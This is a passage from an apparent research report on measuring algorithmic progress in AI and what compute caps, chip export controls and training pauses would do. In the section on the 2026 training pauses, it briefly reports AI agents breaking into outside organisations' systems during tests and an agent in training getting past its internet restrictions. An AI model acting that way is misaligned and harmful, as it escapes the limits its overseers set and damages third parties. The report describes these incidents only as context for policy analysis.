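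### Ablations and the compute-equivalent gain

In an *ablation*, a researcher removes or replaces one part of a working training recipe and trains the model again with the same compute and data. The researcher sets the method, so this is an intervention in the sense of Pearl's do(). The same team trains both models, which rules out the selection bias that Whitfill described in comparisons between laboratories. Repeating the runs reduces the remaining random variation between them.

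Researchers usually express the result as a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a better method reduces the training compute needed for the same performance. If the old method needs 10²⁰ operations to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 4 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 2.5. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, treats the gain as a function f(C) of compute. The new method with C/f(C) operations performs as well as the old method with C operations. If f has the same value at every scale, one small experiment is enough to find it. Otherwise researchers have to repeat the experiment at several scales.

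Gundlach and colleagues started from a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (nearly all current language models are Transformers). They changed one part at a time, adjusted the learning rate (the size of the steps in which training alters the model), and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which all the versions could reach.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
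|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two functions applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| Different schedules for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05 |
| Rescaling signals before each layer's main step, not after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD, two rules for updating the parameters | 1.67 |

Adjusting the settings matters because a method can look poor just because its settings are wrong. Researchers long thought SGD was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, but a 2025 study found that the gap was very small with well-chosen settings. A laboratory that had to give up AdamW would have good reason to search for such settings, so an ablation may overstate how much the laboratory would lose.

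### Several changes at once

Multiplying the gains in the table can overstate their total effect. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing four parts of a modern Transformer back to their older versions. The product of the separate gains implied a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33-fold. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard design before 2017, which reads text in order and carries forward a running summary. The predicted gain was 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

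Their explanation is that the parts of a recipe suit one another. Someone who put a Model T engine into a modern car might get a worse car than the original Model T. So a single ablation measures what a laboratory would lose if it dropped one part and left the rest alone. The laboratory should lose less if it has time to redesign the other parts.

How far the gains fall short of their product is less certain. The factors 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to runs of many sizes. Using individual training runs instead, the paper gets 2.7 and 5.9, and 2.7 is much closer than 1.33 to the predicted 3.55.

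### Gains that grow with scale

In further experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^−α

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid on this text. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the older version and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the losses of an old and a new method equal gives

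f(C) = constant × C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

When the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. The two Transformers have nearly equal exponents, so the gain between them is nearly constant. Between the LSTM and the modern Transformer, the power is 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9. The measured gain was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. At the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the fitted curves imply a gain of about 77.

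Extending these curves to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations gives the paper's reconstruction of algorithmic progress:

- The change from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352.
- A better division of compute between model size and data contributes 3.7. Kaplan's 2020 scaling law favoured large models, while Hoffmann's 2022 law increases both equally.
- The other changes contribute 2.6 together, including a factor of 2 from other studies for *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parts for each word.

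The unrounded factors multiply to 3,360, compared with the 22,000 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues inferred from published models. The first two factors account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both increase with compute.

The first factor depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude below the budgets of interest, and that the dependence on scale might change over that range. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25 percent while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, and the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. This range includes the historical estimate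 of 22,000, so the experiments don't show that the estimate is wrong. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress across the whole range.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the factor of 3.7 from published formulas, not from an experiment, by assuming that developers followed first one law and then the other. They say that the factor provides no causal evidence.

Independent work shows the same general pattern. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes ablations on a model with 165 million parameters, in which three changes that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5. Drawing on earlier studies, he estimates that the Transformer's gain at large scale is 10 to 50 or more. He also gives multi-query attention as an example of a method whose benefit a small experiment would miss. It saves memory, which was not a major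 concern for the small models on which researchers first tested it in 2019 but became one as models grew.

A change in training method can also become less useful as scale increases. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a paper finding that filtering the training data helps at small scale but becomes counterproductive with enough compute.

### The cost of a ban

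A rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline, or *reference algorithm*, used to measure it. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with 4.1 times the compute of the year before, the historical average for notable models, and changes nothing else. An LSTM's compute would have to grow roughly 6.7-fold each year to keep up, so the developer's methods improve by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs. They are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so yearly progress against that baseline is zero.

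The delay from banning a method also depends on what developers would use in its place and how much compute they have. For mixture-of-experts models, the natural replacement is an ordinary Transformer. With a gain of 2, and compute growing fourfold a year, a ban would set a developer back by half a year of compute growth. But Forethought cites two studies that find larger gains, 7 at 10²² operations and 20 at 10²⁰, and in both the gain rises with scale. Gains of 7 and 20 would mean setbacks of 1.4 and 2.2 years.

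The replacement is much harder to guess for a ban on Transformers. Developers would try newer designs rather than go back to the LSTMs of 2012. These designs would include improved LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues deliberately left out, and developers would invest far more in them than anyone has so far. The factor of 352 is therefore probably far larger than the ban's long-run effect.

Banning a training method causes a fixed delay if the method's gain is constant, but a growing delay if the gain increases with scale. With an exponent of 0.067 instead of 0.093, the logarithm of the avoidable loss falls 28 percent more slowly for the same growth in compute. In that case, a forecaster would have to lower the slope of the trend as well as its level.

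Counting operations also misses some effects of changing a training method. FlashAttention, a faster way to organise a Transformer's calculations on a chip, doesn't change the number of operations, so a ban on it would appear to have no effect, even though training would take longer and use more energy. Other methods mainly prevent large training runs from failing, a benefit that experiments on small models can't measure.

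### Better data

In the broad sense, a training method includes the choice of data. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data, partly because a model's loss depends on the text used to test it. Comparing training datasets requires measuring what the models can do.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined seven model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public datasets from the same years. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Their best estimates of the gain over the whole period were 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes. This design is stronger than changing one part of a single baseline because it shows how each dataset performs with each recipe.

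They conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. Their compute figures support this less well. Multiplying the separate gains would give about 44-fold over six years, but changing recipe and data together gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the same period. As in the ablations, multiplying separate gains would greatly overstate their joint effect.

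The choice of test also affects the result. The Pile, a 2020 dataset with scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than a 2019 dataset of ordinary web pages. Patel and Han think this is because the benchmarks consist of questions in everyday English. A test of programming would probably have ranked the datasets differently. Patel and Han also expect data quality to matter less for larger models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text. They credit model research mainly with making very large training runs possible.

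### From loss to capabilities

Regulators care about a model's loss only because it affects what the model can do. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to use benchmark scores to connect compute with complex abilities. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families and found that three combinations of scores explained about 97 percent of the variation in scores. The first, a kind of average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80 percent alone.

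Let S be a model's position on these three dimensions. The *observational scaling law* consists of two equations:

S = θ log C + ν

success rate = σ(β · S + α)

Here σ is the logistic function, as in METR's regression. Each family has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently it converts compute into ability. The second equation is the same for all families, so researchers can fit it to many more models than any one developer has released.

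The predictions did well on models outside the fitted data. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on tests of agents, which are systems that act over many steps. In May 2024 they also published predictions for future models, and these were accurate for models released by the start of September.

The second equation is still a forecasting tool, because S describes finished models and nobody set its value. Programming scores have a large weight in the prediction of agent performance, but adding code to the training data wouldn't necessarily produce better agents. Models might score well on both because their developers have good data and skilled staff.

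In one part of the study, Ruan and colleagues did intervene. They gave the same models mathematics problems with and without *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which worked examples lead the model to write out its reasoning before answering. The difference between a model's two results is the causal effect of the prompting on that model. They then fitted separate curves to the two sets of results for weaker models and successfully predicted both sets for stronger ones, including a benefit that grew with ability. They used the regression only to extend an experimental effect to other models, which requires a weaker assumption than using it to discover the effect.

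One way to compare model families is to estimate how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model. This is a compute-equivalent gain with Llama 2 as the reference algorithm, so choosing a different reference family can change the estimate.

### Training on the test task

A family's efficiency may also partly reflect how well its developer prepared it for the benchmarks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this preparation from cheating with leaked answers. Developers legitimately add question-and-answer material to the training data, or choose data that raise benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct version, in which developers train a classifier to find documents that resemble benchmark questions and keep the tenth of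 the text it ranks highest.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models from before and after November 2023. At equal training compute, the newer ones scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on similar questions. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

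They supported this result with two interventions. When they gave the extra training only to some of the older models, those models gained 9 and 22 points, similar to the newer models' lead. They also took two other benchmarks on which newer models had no lead and changed the questions to multiple choice, as on MMLU. The newer models then led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised answers would not explain this lead, because it appeared only after the format changed.

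When models were equally prepared for the test, the measured improvement in what developers could achieve with a given amount of compute was about a sixth as large. Estimates of algorithmic progress based on benchmark scores may therefore count practice for the test as greater efficiency. The same problem could affect the large differences between developers that Mertens and colleagues found, and the gain from data in Patel and Han's experiment, which also relied on multiple-choice tests.

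Equal preparation also removes a real difference between models, since a model that answers questions well without extra training is more useful to most people than one that needs it. The adjusted scores are more useful to a regulator worried about what a determined user could get out of a model, but the scores as released are more relevant to the model's effects on ordinary users.

### Reasoning models

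Reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, is a likely cause of the faster growth in METR's time horizon since 2024, but better data and higher spending may also have contributed. Ruan and colleagues' equations can't show which of these factors were responsible, because the last models they tested came out just before the first reasoning models.

If a new training method gives the same gain at every scale, capabilities jump once and then grow at the old pace. If the gain increases with compute, capabilities grow faster than before as long as compute keeps rising. Forethought considers the second case likely for reinforcement learning but finds no study that measures how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

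One reason to expect the effect of reinforcement learning to depend on scale is that a model that never succeeds at a task earns no reward to learn from. Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning began to work partly because earlier training on better data had made models good enough to earn some reward. On this account, giving up reinforcement learning would have set language-model developers back very little in 2020 but could set them back a great deal now. However, Epoch AI's Ho notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explain this more easily than methods whose gains grow with scale.

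In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) studied how much of the improvement in reasoning comes from familiarity with the test. They compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. On mathematics benchmarks, the published scores of the larger versions averaged 27 points above the base model's. Wang and Heckel then had every model practise in the same way, first on a single question with a known answer, and then on the benchmark's questions without the answers. In the second stage, a model earned a reward when its answer agreed with the majority of its own attempts. After this preparation, the gap almost disappeared. In a separate check, models did about as well on questions they hadn't practised on.

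Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains are not gains in reasoning. But the preparation they gave the base models was itself a small amount of reinforcement learning, and it achieved nearly as much as the full training. A ban on reinforcement learning that also covered this preparation would leave the models with their original, much lower scores. The experiment also covers only models with at most 7 billion parameters and one kind of task, so it provides little evidence about the agents that METR tests.

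The exception in their results was a group of models *distilled* from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. In distillation, a model is trained on the output of a stronger one. This can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. The distilled reasoning models stayed ahead of the base models even after equal preparation. Researchers who ran an ablation on such a small model would attribute the advantage to better data. But DeepSeek had trained R1 by reinforcement learning, so a ban on that method would also have eliminated the source of that data.

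## Compute caps, export controls and pauses

Experiments on trained models measure how much a known method helps, but a limit on compute would also affect which methods researchers discover. No government has imposed a general compute cap on AI research whose effects we could study, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from published papers that record how much compute past discoveries took, US restrictions on chip exports to China since 2022, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses of some of their training in 2026.

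### Thirty-six innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses the published record to estimate what a compute cap would have prevented. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. He chose these models partly because their developers described the training in great detail. All the innovations concern *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text.

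For each innovation, he estimated the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including the ablations, and added up the results. Where he could, he also recorded the *hardware capacity*, the number of operations per second that the researchers' chips could perform. The experiments in the Transformer paper, for example, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips.

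Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to check them, but they may need many chips at once. ZeRO, which divides the memory needed for training among many chips, took hardware equal to about 50 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip.

For the other 27, the compute behind an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Compute per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers' spending per innovation roughly doubled each year.

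Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fit under various limits. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would still have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He draws the same conclusion about American export controls, because rival states probably have enough hardware already.

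The figure of one half is an average over more than a decade. Sorting his list by date gives a different picture:

| Date of innovation | Number | Within a cap of 2 × 10²¹ operations (roughly GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2022 | 22 | 17 |
| 2023 | 6 | 4 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

The same cap would have blocked few of the early innovations and all of the latest ones. The bottom row is the relevant one for a regulator considering a cap now. Barnett also extends the trend to 2028, when the median innovation would take 10²⁴ operations or about 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that caps at those levels may slow progress, but they would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

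The count also gives every innovation the same weight, but half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the progress. The Transformer falls well under the GPT-2 cap, while Hoffmann's scaling law, which took about 10²³ operations, is far above it.

### The direction of the biases

These counts measure the effect of a cap only if researchers under it would have done the same work they actually did, minus the projects that exceeded it. But a cap would have given them good reason to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. Barnett expects that they would also have looked for different innovations that take less compute to find and are more useful in small models. His estimate therefore overstates the effect of a cap.

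Researchers can also make up for having fewer chips by running them for longer. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of their capacity for a year perform about 10²³ operations, some fifty times as many as GPT-2's training took. So a cap of eight H100s is much looser than a cap set at GPT-2's training compute, although each allows about half of the innovations. A cap on operations might also reset periodically. One of Barnett's examples is an allowance of 10²¹ operations a month for each laboratory.

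Other omissions make the estimate too low. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and the demonstration that a method works at scale often comes in a later paper by other researchers. The counts also leave out the earlier research each innovation built on. The published figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used, though not on the compute they needed.

These errors affect the overall count less than one might expect. Of the 36 innovations, 15 (42 percent) would have fit under the GPT-2 cap if each had required ten times the published compute, and 25 (69 percent) if each had required a tenth of it. But even at a tenth of the published compute, only one of the eight innovations of 2024 would have fit.

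It is harder to say which way the restriction to pre-training biases the result. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67 percent in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent in late 2026, while the share of later training stages, such as reinforcement learning, rose from about 5 to 55 percent. A cap imposed today would mostly affect research that isn't on Barnett's list. The list also omits innovations made inside closed laboratories.

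### Finding a method and benefiting from it

Josephson reaches almost the opposite conclusion about export controls. He attributes nearly all of the cumulative gain from better algorithms, perhaps 99 percent, to methods that help only with a lot of compute. He infers that hardware restrictions will slow progress because laboratories without large machines can't find and test these methods, though smaller improvements will continue.

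A method can be discovered with little compute even if it needs a lot to be useful. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but its inventors used only about a fiftieth of GPT-2's training compute. A cap at GPT-2's level would therefore have allowed the Transformer's discovery but prevented anyone from getting most of its benefit.

DeepSeek-V3, which Josephson uses as an example, falls in between. Its final training run took 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, compared with 30.8 million hours on the more powerful H100 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. He credits its performance to methods that work best at scale, including DeepSeek's own version of mixture-of-experts and a technique for compressing the model's working memory. In Barnett's list, these two methods took 1.2 × 10²³ and 1.6 × 10²³ operations, far more than GPT-2 but less than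 5 percent of what Epoch AI estimates for a V3 training run. A cap set above the level for the methods but below the level for the training run would have stopped DeepSeek from training the model but not from developing the methods.

The researcher Tom Davidson disagrees with Josephson's argument. He argues that laboratories can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer runs take place at frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. If that is right, a cap of eight H100s would seriously impede algorithmic progress, while a cap of several thousand might have little effect.

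A blind test could help settle how much a compute cap would slow the discovery of better methods. Laboratories have records of methods that looked promising, only some of which worked in large models. Researchers who don't know the outcomes could try a sample of these methods with budgets of 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations, then choose which ones to scale up. If they pick the successful methods about as often with the smallest budget as with the largest, a cap would do little to slow discovery. If their choices are no better than chance below some budget, a cap below that level would stop this kind of progress.

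An easier check, which Barnett suggests as future work, is to measure each innovation's compute-equivalent gain and compare it with the compute used to find it. If most of the total gain comes from innovations that took more compute than the cap allows, Josephson's inference is right for that cap, even though half of the innovations could still be found under it.

### Chip controls on China

The closest thing to a real compute restriction is the American ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. Nobody outside the Chinese laboratories knows how much compute they lost, or when, which makes the ban less useful as a natural experiment than a sudden loss of a known share would be.

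Nvidia responded to the first rule with the A800 and H800, which *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes as basically the banned chips with slower connections and, in the H800, weaker high-precision arithmetic. The United States banned these too in 2023. DeepSeek still relied on H800s for V3 and its reasoning model R1, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The success of those models in the winter of 2024–25 is therefore little evidence of what a laboratory can do without such chips.

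Companies also stockpiled chips and rented cloud computing power (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) used traces in published code to identify the chips Tencent had used, and found that major Chinese firms were still obtaining restricted ones. Chinese developers later reached Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through smuggling and data centres abroad, according to a South Korean news report (SBS, *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄*). Renting was a legal grey area. The US Commerce Department had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

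*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the export controls include no means of detecting chips that reach China through third countries. This makes it harder to use the controls as an instrumental variable for compute, because the estimate depends on how much they reduced Chinese compute. For a given drop in Chinese capabilities, the implied elasticity of capabilities with respect to compute is more than three times as large if the controls halved Chinese compute as it is if they cut it by 90 percent.

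A regulator may only want to know what the export controls achieved as the government enforced them, smuggling included. Estimating that effect requires a good measure of capability, but it doesn't require knowing how much compute China lost.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It measured the gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, used a similar method and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring of 2026.

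The choice of benchmarks greatly affects how far behind V4 appears. V4 looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report. CAISI had committed in advance to its set of tests, some of which are not public. On those tests, the odds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would solve a given task were about 12 times V4's odds.

Other measures disagree even more. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2 percent in a test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The British and American governments ran the tests together, and one required a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But in October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence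 put the gap between Chinese and American models at only 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. That figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single benchmark, LiveBench (Mint, *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). When the best models are near the top of a scale, a small difference in scores can correspond to a large difference in ability.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute also roughly indicate what happens when training compute stops growing. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, used about 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations and scored 139.3 on the index. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, used only slightly more, about 4.2 × 10²⁴, and scored 145.1, a rise of nearly six points in under ten months. Most other leading Chinese models that year used similar amounts, though Alibaba's Qwen3-Max may have used over three times as much.

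The American frontier rose faster than the Chinese one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released five weeks after R1, was 2.3 points ahead of it, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 8.9 points ahead of Kimi K2 Thinking. This widening is hard to attribute to compute. Its size depends heavily on the starting date, since another Google model had already doubled the gap to 4.7 points by the end of March 2025, and the scores themselves are uncertain by two points or more. Chinese developers were also learning to train reasoning models in those months, partly by distilling American ones.

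### The missing comparison group

The seven-month lag measures the effect of the controls only if Chinese models would otherwise have been level with American ones. If they would have been two months behind anyway, the controls added five months to the lag, and if they would have been seven months behind, the controls had no effect on it.

To estimate the effect of a restriction, economists usually compare the change in a restricted group with the change in a similar unrestricted one. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first export controls, so it doesn't show how far China lagged before them. There is no good unrestricted group either. The French company Mistral could buy any chip it could afford, but its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 in May 2025, seven points below the version of R1 that DeepSeek released the same month. Mistral and DeepSeek also differ in money, staff and much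 else, so this gap is not good evidence that export controls improve a country's AI models.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls had hindered innovation among those affected. Their research spending and patent filings were higher. But these companies make chips, not AI models, and both measures can rise because a company has to replace something it used to buy. It then spends more for the same result, which is a cost of the controls even if it looks like innovation in the data.

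### Learning from the frontier

A restricted laboratory can also copy from unrestricted ones. DeepSeek-V3 used 17 of the innovations Barnett studied, five of which DeepSeek had developed. A shortage of chips in China would not have stopped other laboratories from developing the remaining 12. Western laboratories also copy from Chinese ones. Llama 3, for example, uses the rotary encoding of word positions, which came from China.

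A simple model shows how copying hides the effect of a restriction. Suppose that the frontier moves forward by 12 months of progress a year, and that a follower makes s months of progress a year through its own research. Copying also closes part of the lag each year, at a rate c. The lag stops changing when

12 = s + c × lag

With s = 6 and c = 1, the follower is six months behind. If an export control halves the follower's own research progress to three months a year, the lag grows to nine months and stays there. The follower then improves as fast as the frontier again, so someone who compares growth rates a few years later will find no effect of the control.

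A global cap that halved research everywhere would slow the frontier to six months of progress a year. The follower would be three months of progress behind, which would take six months to cover at the new pace, so the lag in calendar time would still be six months even though the whole world's progress had halved. Evidence from export controls is therefore of little use for estimating the effect of a global cap, and would probably make such a cap look weaker than it is.

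### The rule of November 2026

A recent change in the controls may turn out to be more informative. BIS (2026), the agency that runs American export controls, announced a rule in mid-November to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to give a Chinese company access to computing power above a set limit. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip capacity. That is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips.

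This limit exceeds the hardware capacity recorded for any innovation in Barnett's list. It also allows fairly large training runs, since 750 chips could train DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours, in about five months. On these figures, the rule restricts training new flagship models much more than searching for better methods.

Moonshot, which prefers to rent computing power abroad, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses that access entirely. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports this estimate from a person familiar with the company. It is one of the few published estimates of how a specific restriction would affect a specific laboratory, and it comes from people who know how the laboratory uses its machines. However, nobody has tested it, and a company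 has reasons to exaggerate such losses to its government or play them down to its investors.

The rule also came into force during a crackdown by OpenAI and Anthropic on the distillation of their models. Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was already late, and one of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to the crackdown. DeepSeek staff estimate that a complete end to distillation would widen their gap with the best American models to nine months, from three to six months now, SBS reports. A wider gap in 2027 could therefore result from either the rule or the crackdown. Changes in how observers measure the gap complicate this further. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that a widely used index of AI models changed its method in recent weeks, and that Chinese models lost ground on the new tests.

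Timing could help to separate the effects of the two policies. Data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, so much of the loss of computing power should come in February 2027, several months after the crackdown on distillation began. But companies may respond before a rule takes effect. Lawyers called this rule "long-awaited", and Moonshot has reportedly given up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. A delay that begins in November could therefore be a response to computing power that a laboratory expects to lose in February.

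Laboratories also differ in how much they depend on rented chips abroad. A researcher could compare Moonshot's releases before and after the rule with those of a laboratory that owns most of its chips, such as DeepSeek. This would remove the effects of anything that influences both equally, including general progress in AI, but not the effects of distillation controls that hit one harder. Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and if it buys processors that DeepSeek would otherwise have used, the rule would slow DeepSeek too, and the comparison would underestimate the rule's effect on Moonshot.

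### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their own training after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI paused its deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions.

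The August pauses provide little evidence about how interventions affect capability. Even if a two-week pause stopped all progress, the time horizon would be only 5 to 8 percent shorter, depending on whether it doubles every seven months or every four. METR's measurements are far too noisy to detect such a small difference, even for models within the range of its tasks. The pauses also covered only part of the laboratories' work. Researchers could continue other experiments and use the idle machines for them, so the pauses may have delayed progress by less than their full length.

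The timing of pauses also makes their effects hard to estimate. The laboratories paused when their models did something alarming, which is more likely when models have just become much more capable. Doctors face the same difficulty when they judge a drug by its users, who are already sicker than other people. Comparing laboratories that paused with those that did not might therefore show that pausing is associated with faster progress. If a model comes out late after a pause, the delay may be due to the extra safety work rather than the missed training.

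Researchers could still use the pauses to answer some questions about how laboratories behave. The laboratories' internal records would show where the idle compute went, how long it took to restart a halted run, and whether staff found anything useful in the meantime. Researchers would also need to find out whether competitors sped up. Modeling a longer pause requires numbers for all of these, which are currently guesses. But the measured numbers would come from pauses that everyone expected to end soon, and, as Lucas's tax credit example shows, they may be a poor guide to a lasting pause.

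The more China's progress depends on copying American progress, the longer a pause could last before China caught up. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. This would be right if Chinese progress did not depend on American progress. In the model of copying, if the frontier stops completely, a follower that starts six months behind takes about eight months to catch up, because there is less and less left to copy.

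### Better designs

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and seeing how much each achieves. Suppose 40 research teams work on better pre-training for six months. A lottery gives half of them 10²¹ operations each, about what one H100 does in a month, and the other half ten times as much. The experimenters then test every team's best method in the same larger training run and calculate its compute-equivalent gain. If the gains typically vary by a factor of two between teams with equal budgets, the experiment would measure the effect of tenfold compute to within a factor of about 1.5, which is enough to distinguish no effect from a threefold one.

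The chips for this experiment would cost much less than the researchers. But with budgets of 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, which are closer to what recent innovations required, it would need about 1,800 H100s for a year, and few organisations outside the leading laboratories could afford that. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that checking whether methods work at the frontier requires a training run of frontier size.

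If teams shared their results, those with little compute could copy the others, as Chinese laboratories do, and the experiment would understate the effect of a universal cap. To measure this, the experimenters could divide the teams into groups that share results only internally, and randomly vary the proportion of teams with small compute budgets in each group. If teams with large budgets achieve less in groups where most teams have small budgets, the difference is how much they lose by having fewer large-budget teams to learn from.

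Public computing programmes could do something similar. When good applications outnumber the available machines, a programme could choose among the nearly equal ones by lottery, which would create a comparison group without taking compute away from anyone.

Outside such experiments, a range is often more honest than a single number. Barnett could find the hardware capacity for only 23 of his 36 innovations, and 14 of those fit within the cap of eight H100s. The 13 missing innovations are not typical, since they include nine of the eleven that took the most operations. The cap would have allowed 39 percent of the full list if none of the missing innovations fit, and 75 percent if all of them did. Narrowing that range requires assumptions beyond the published record.

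The same approach puts limits on the effect of export controls. Suppose that Chinese models would not have been ahead of American ones without the controls, and that having fewer chips did not make Chinese laboratories better. Then the controls have set China back by between zero and seven months on average since 2023, as measured by Epoch AI's index. People who believe that scarcity forced Chinese developers to become more efficient will reject the lower limit. The upper limit doesn't depend on that dispute, and it rules out the claim that the controls, as the United States enforced them up to 2025, set China back by years.

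## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

The evidence so far comes from years in which people did nearly all AI research. A laboratory that wanted more research had to hire staff or buy them more machines. Once AI systems can do a researcher's work, the laboratory can also run more copies of those systems, and better algorithms let it run more copies on the same chips. The effect of a compute cap could then change even if no government had changed its policy. Lucas remarked that new technology makes parameters drift, and here the drift comes from AI, the technology that forecasters are trying to predict.

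Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the supply of research labour after automation as

L = H + A × I / c

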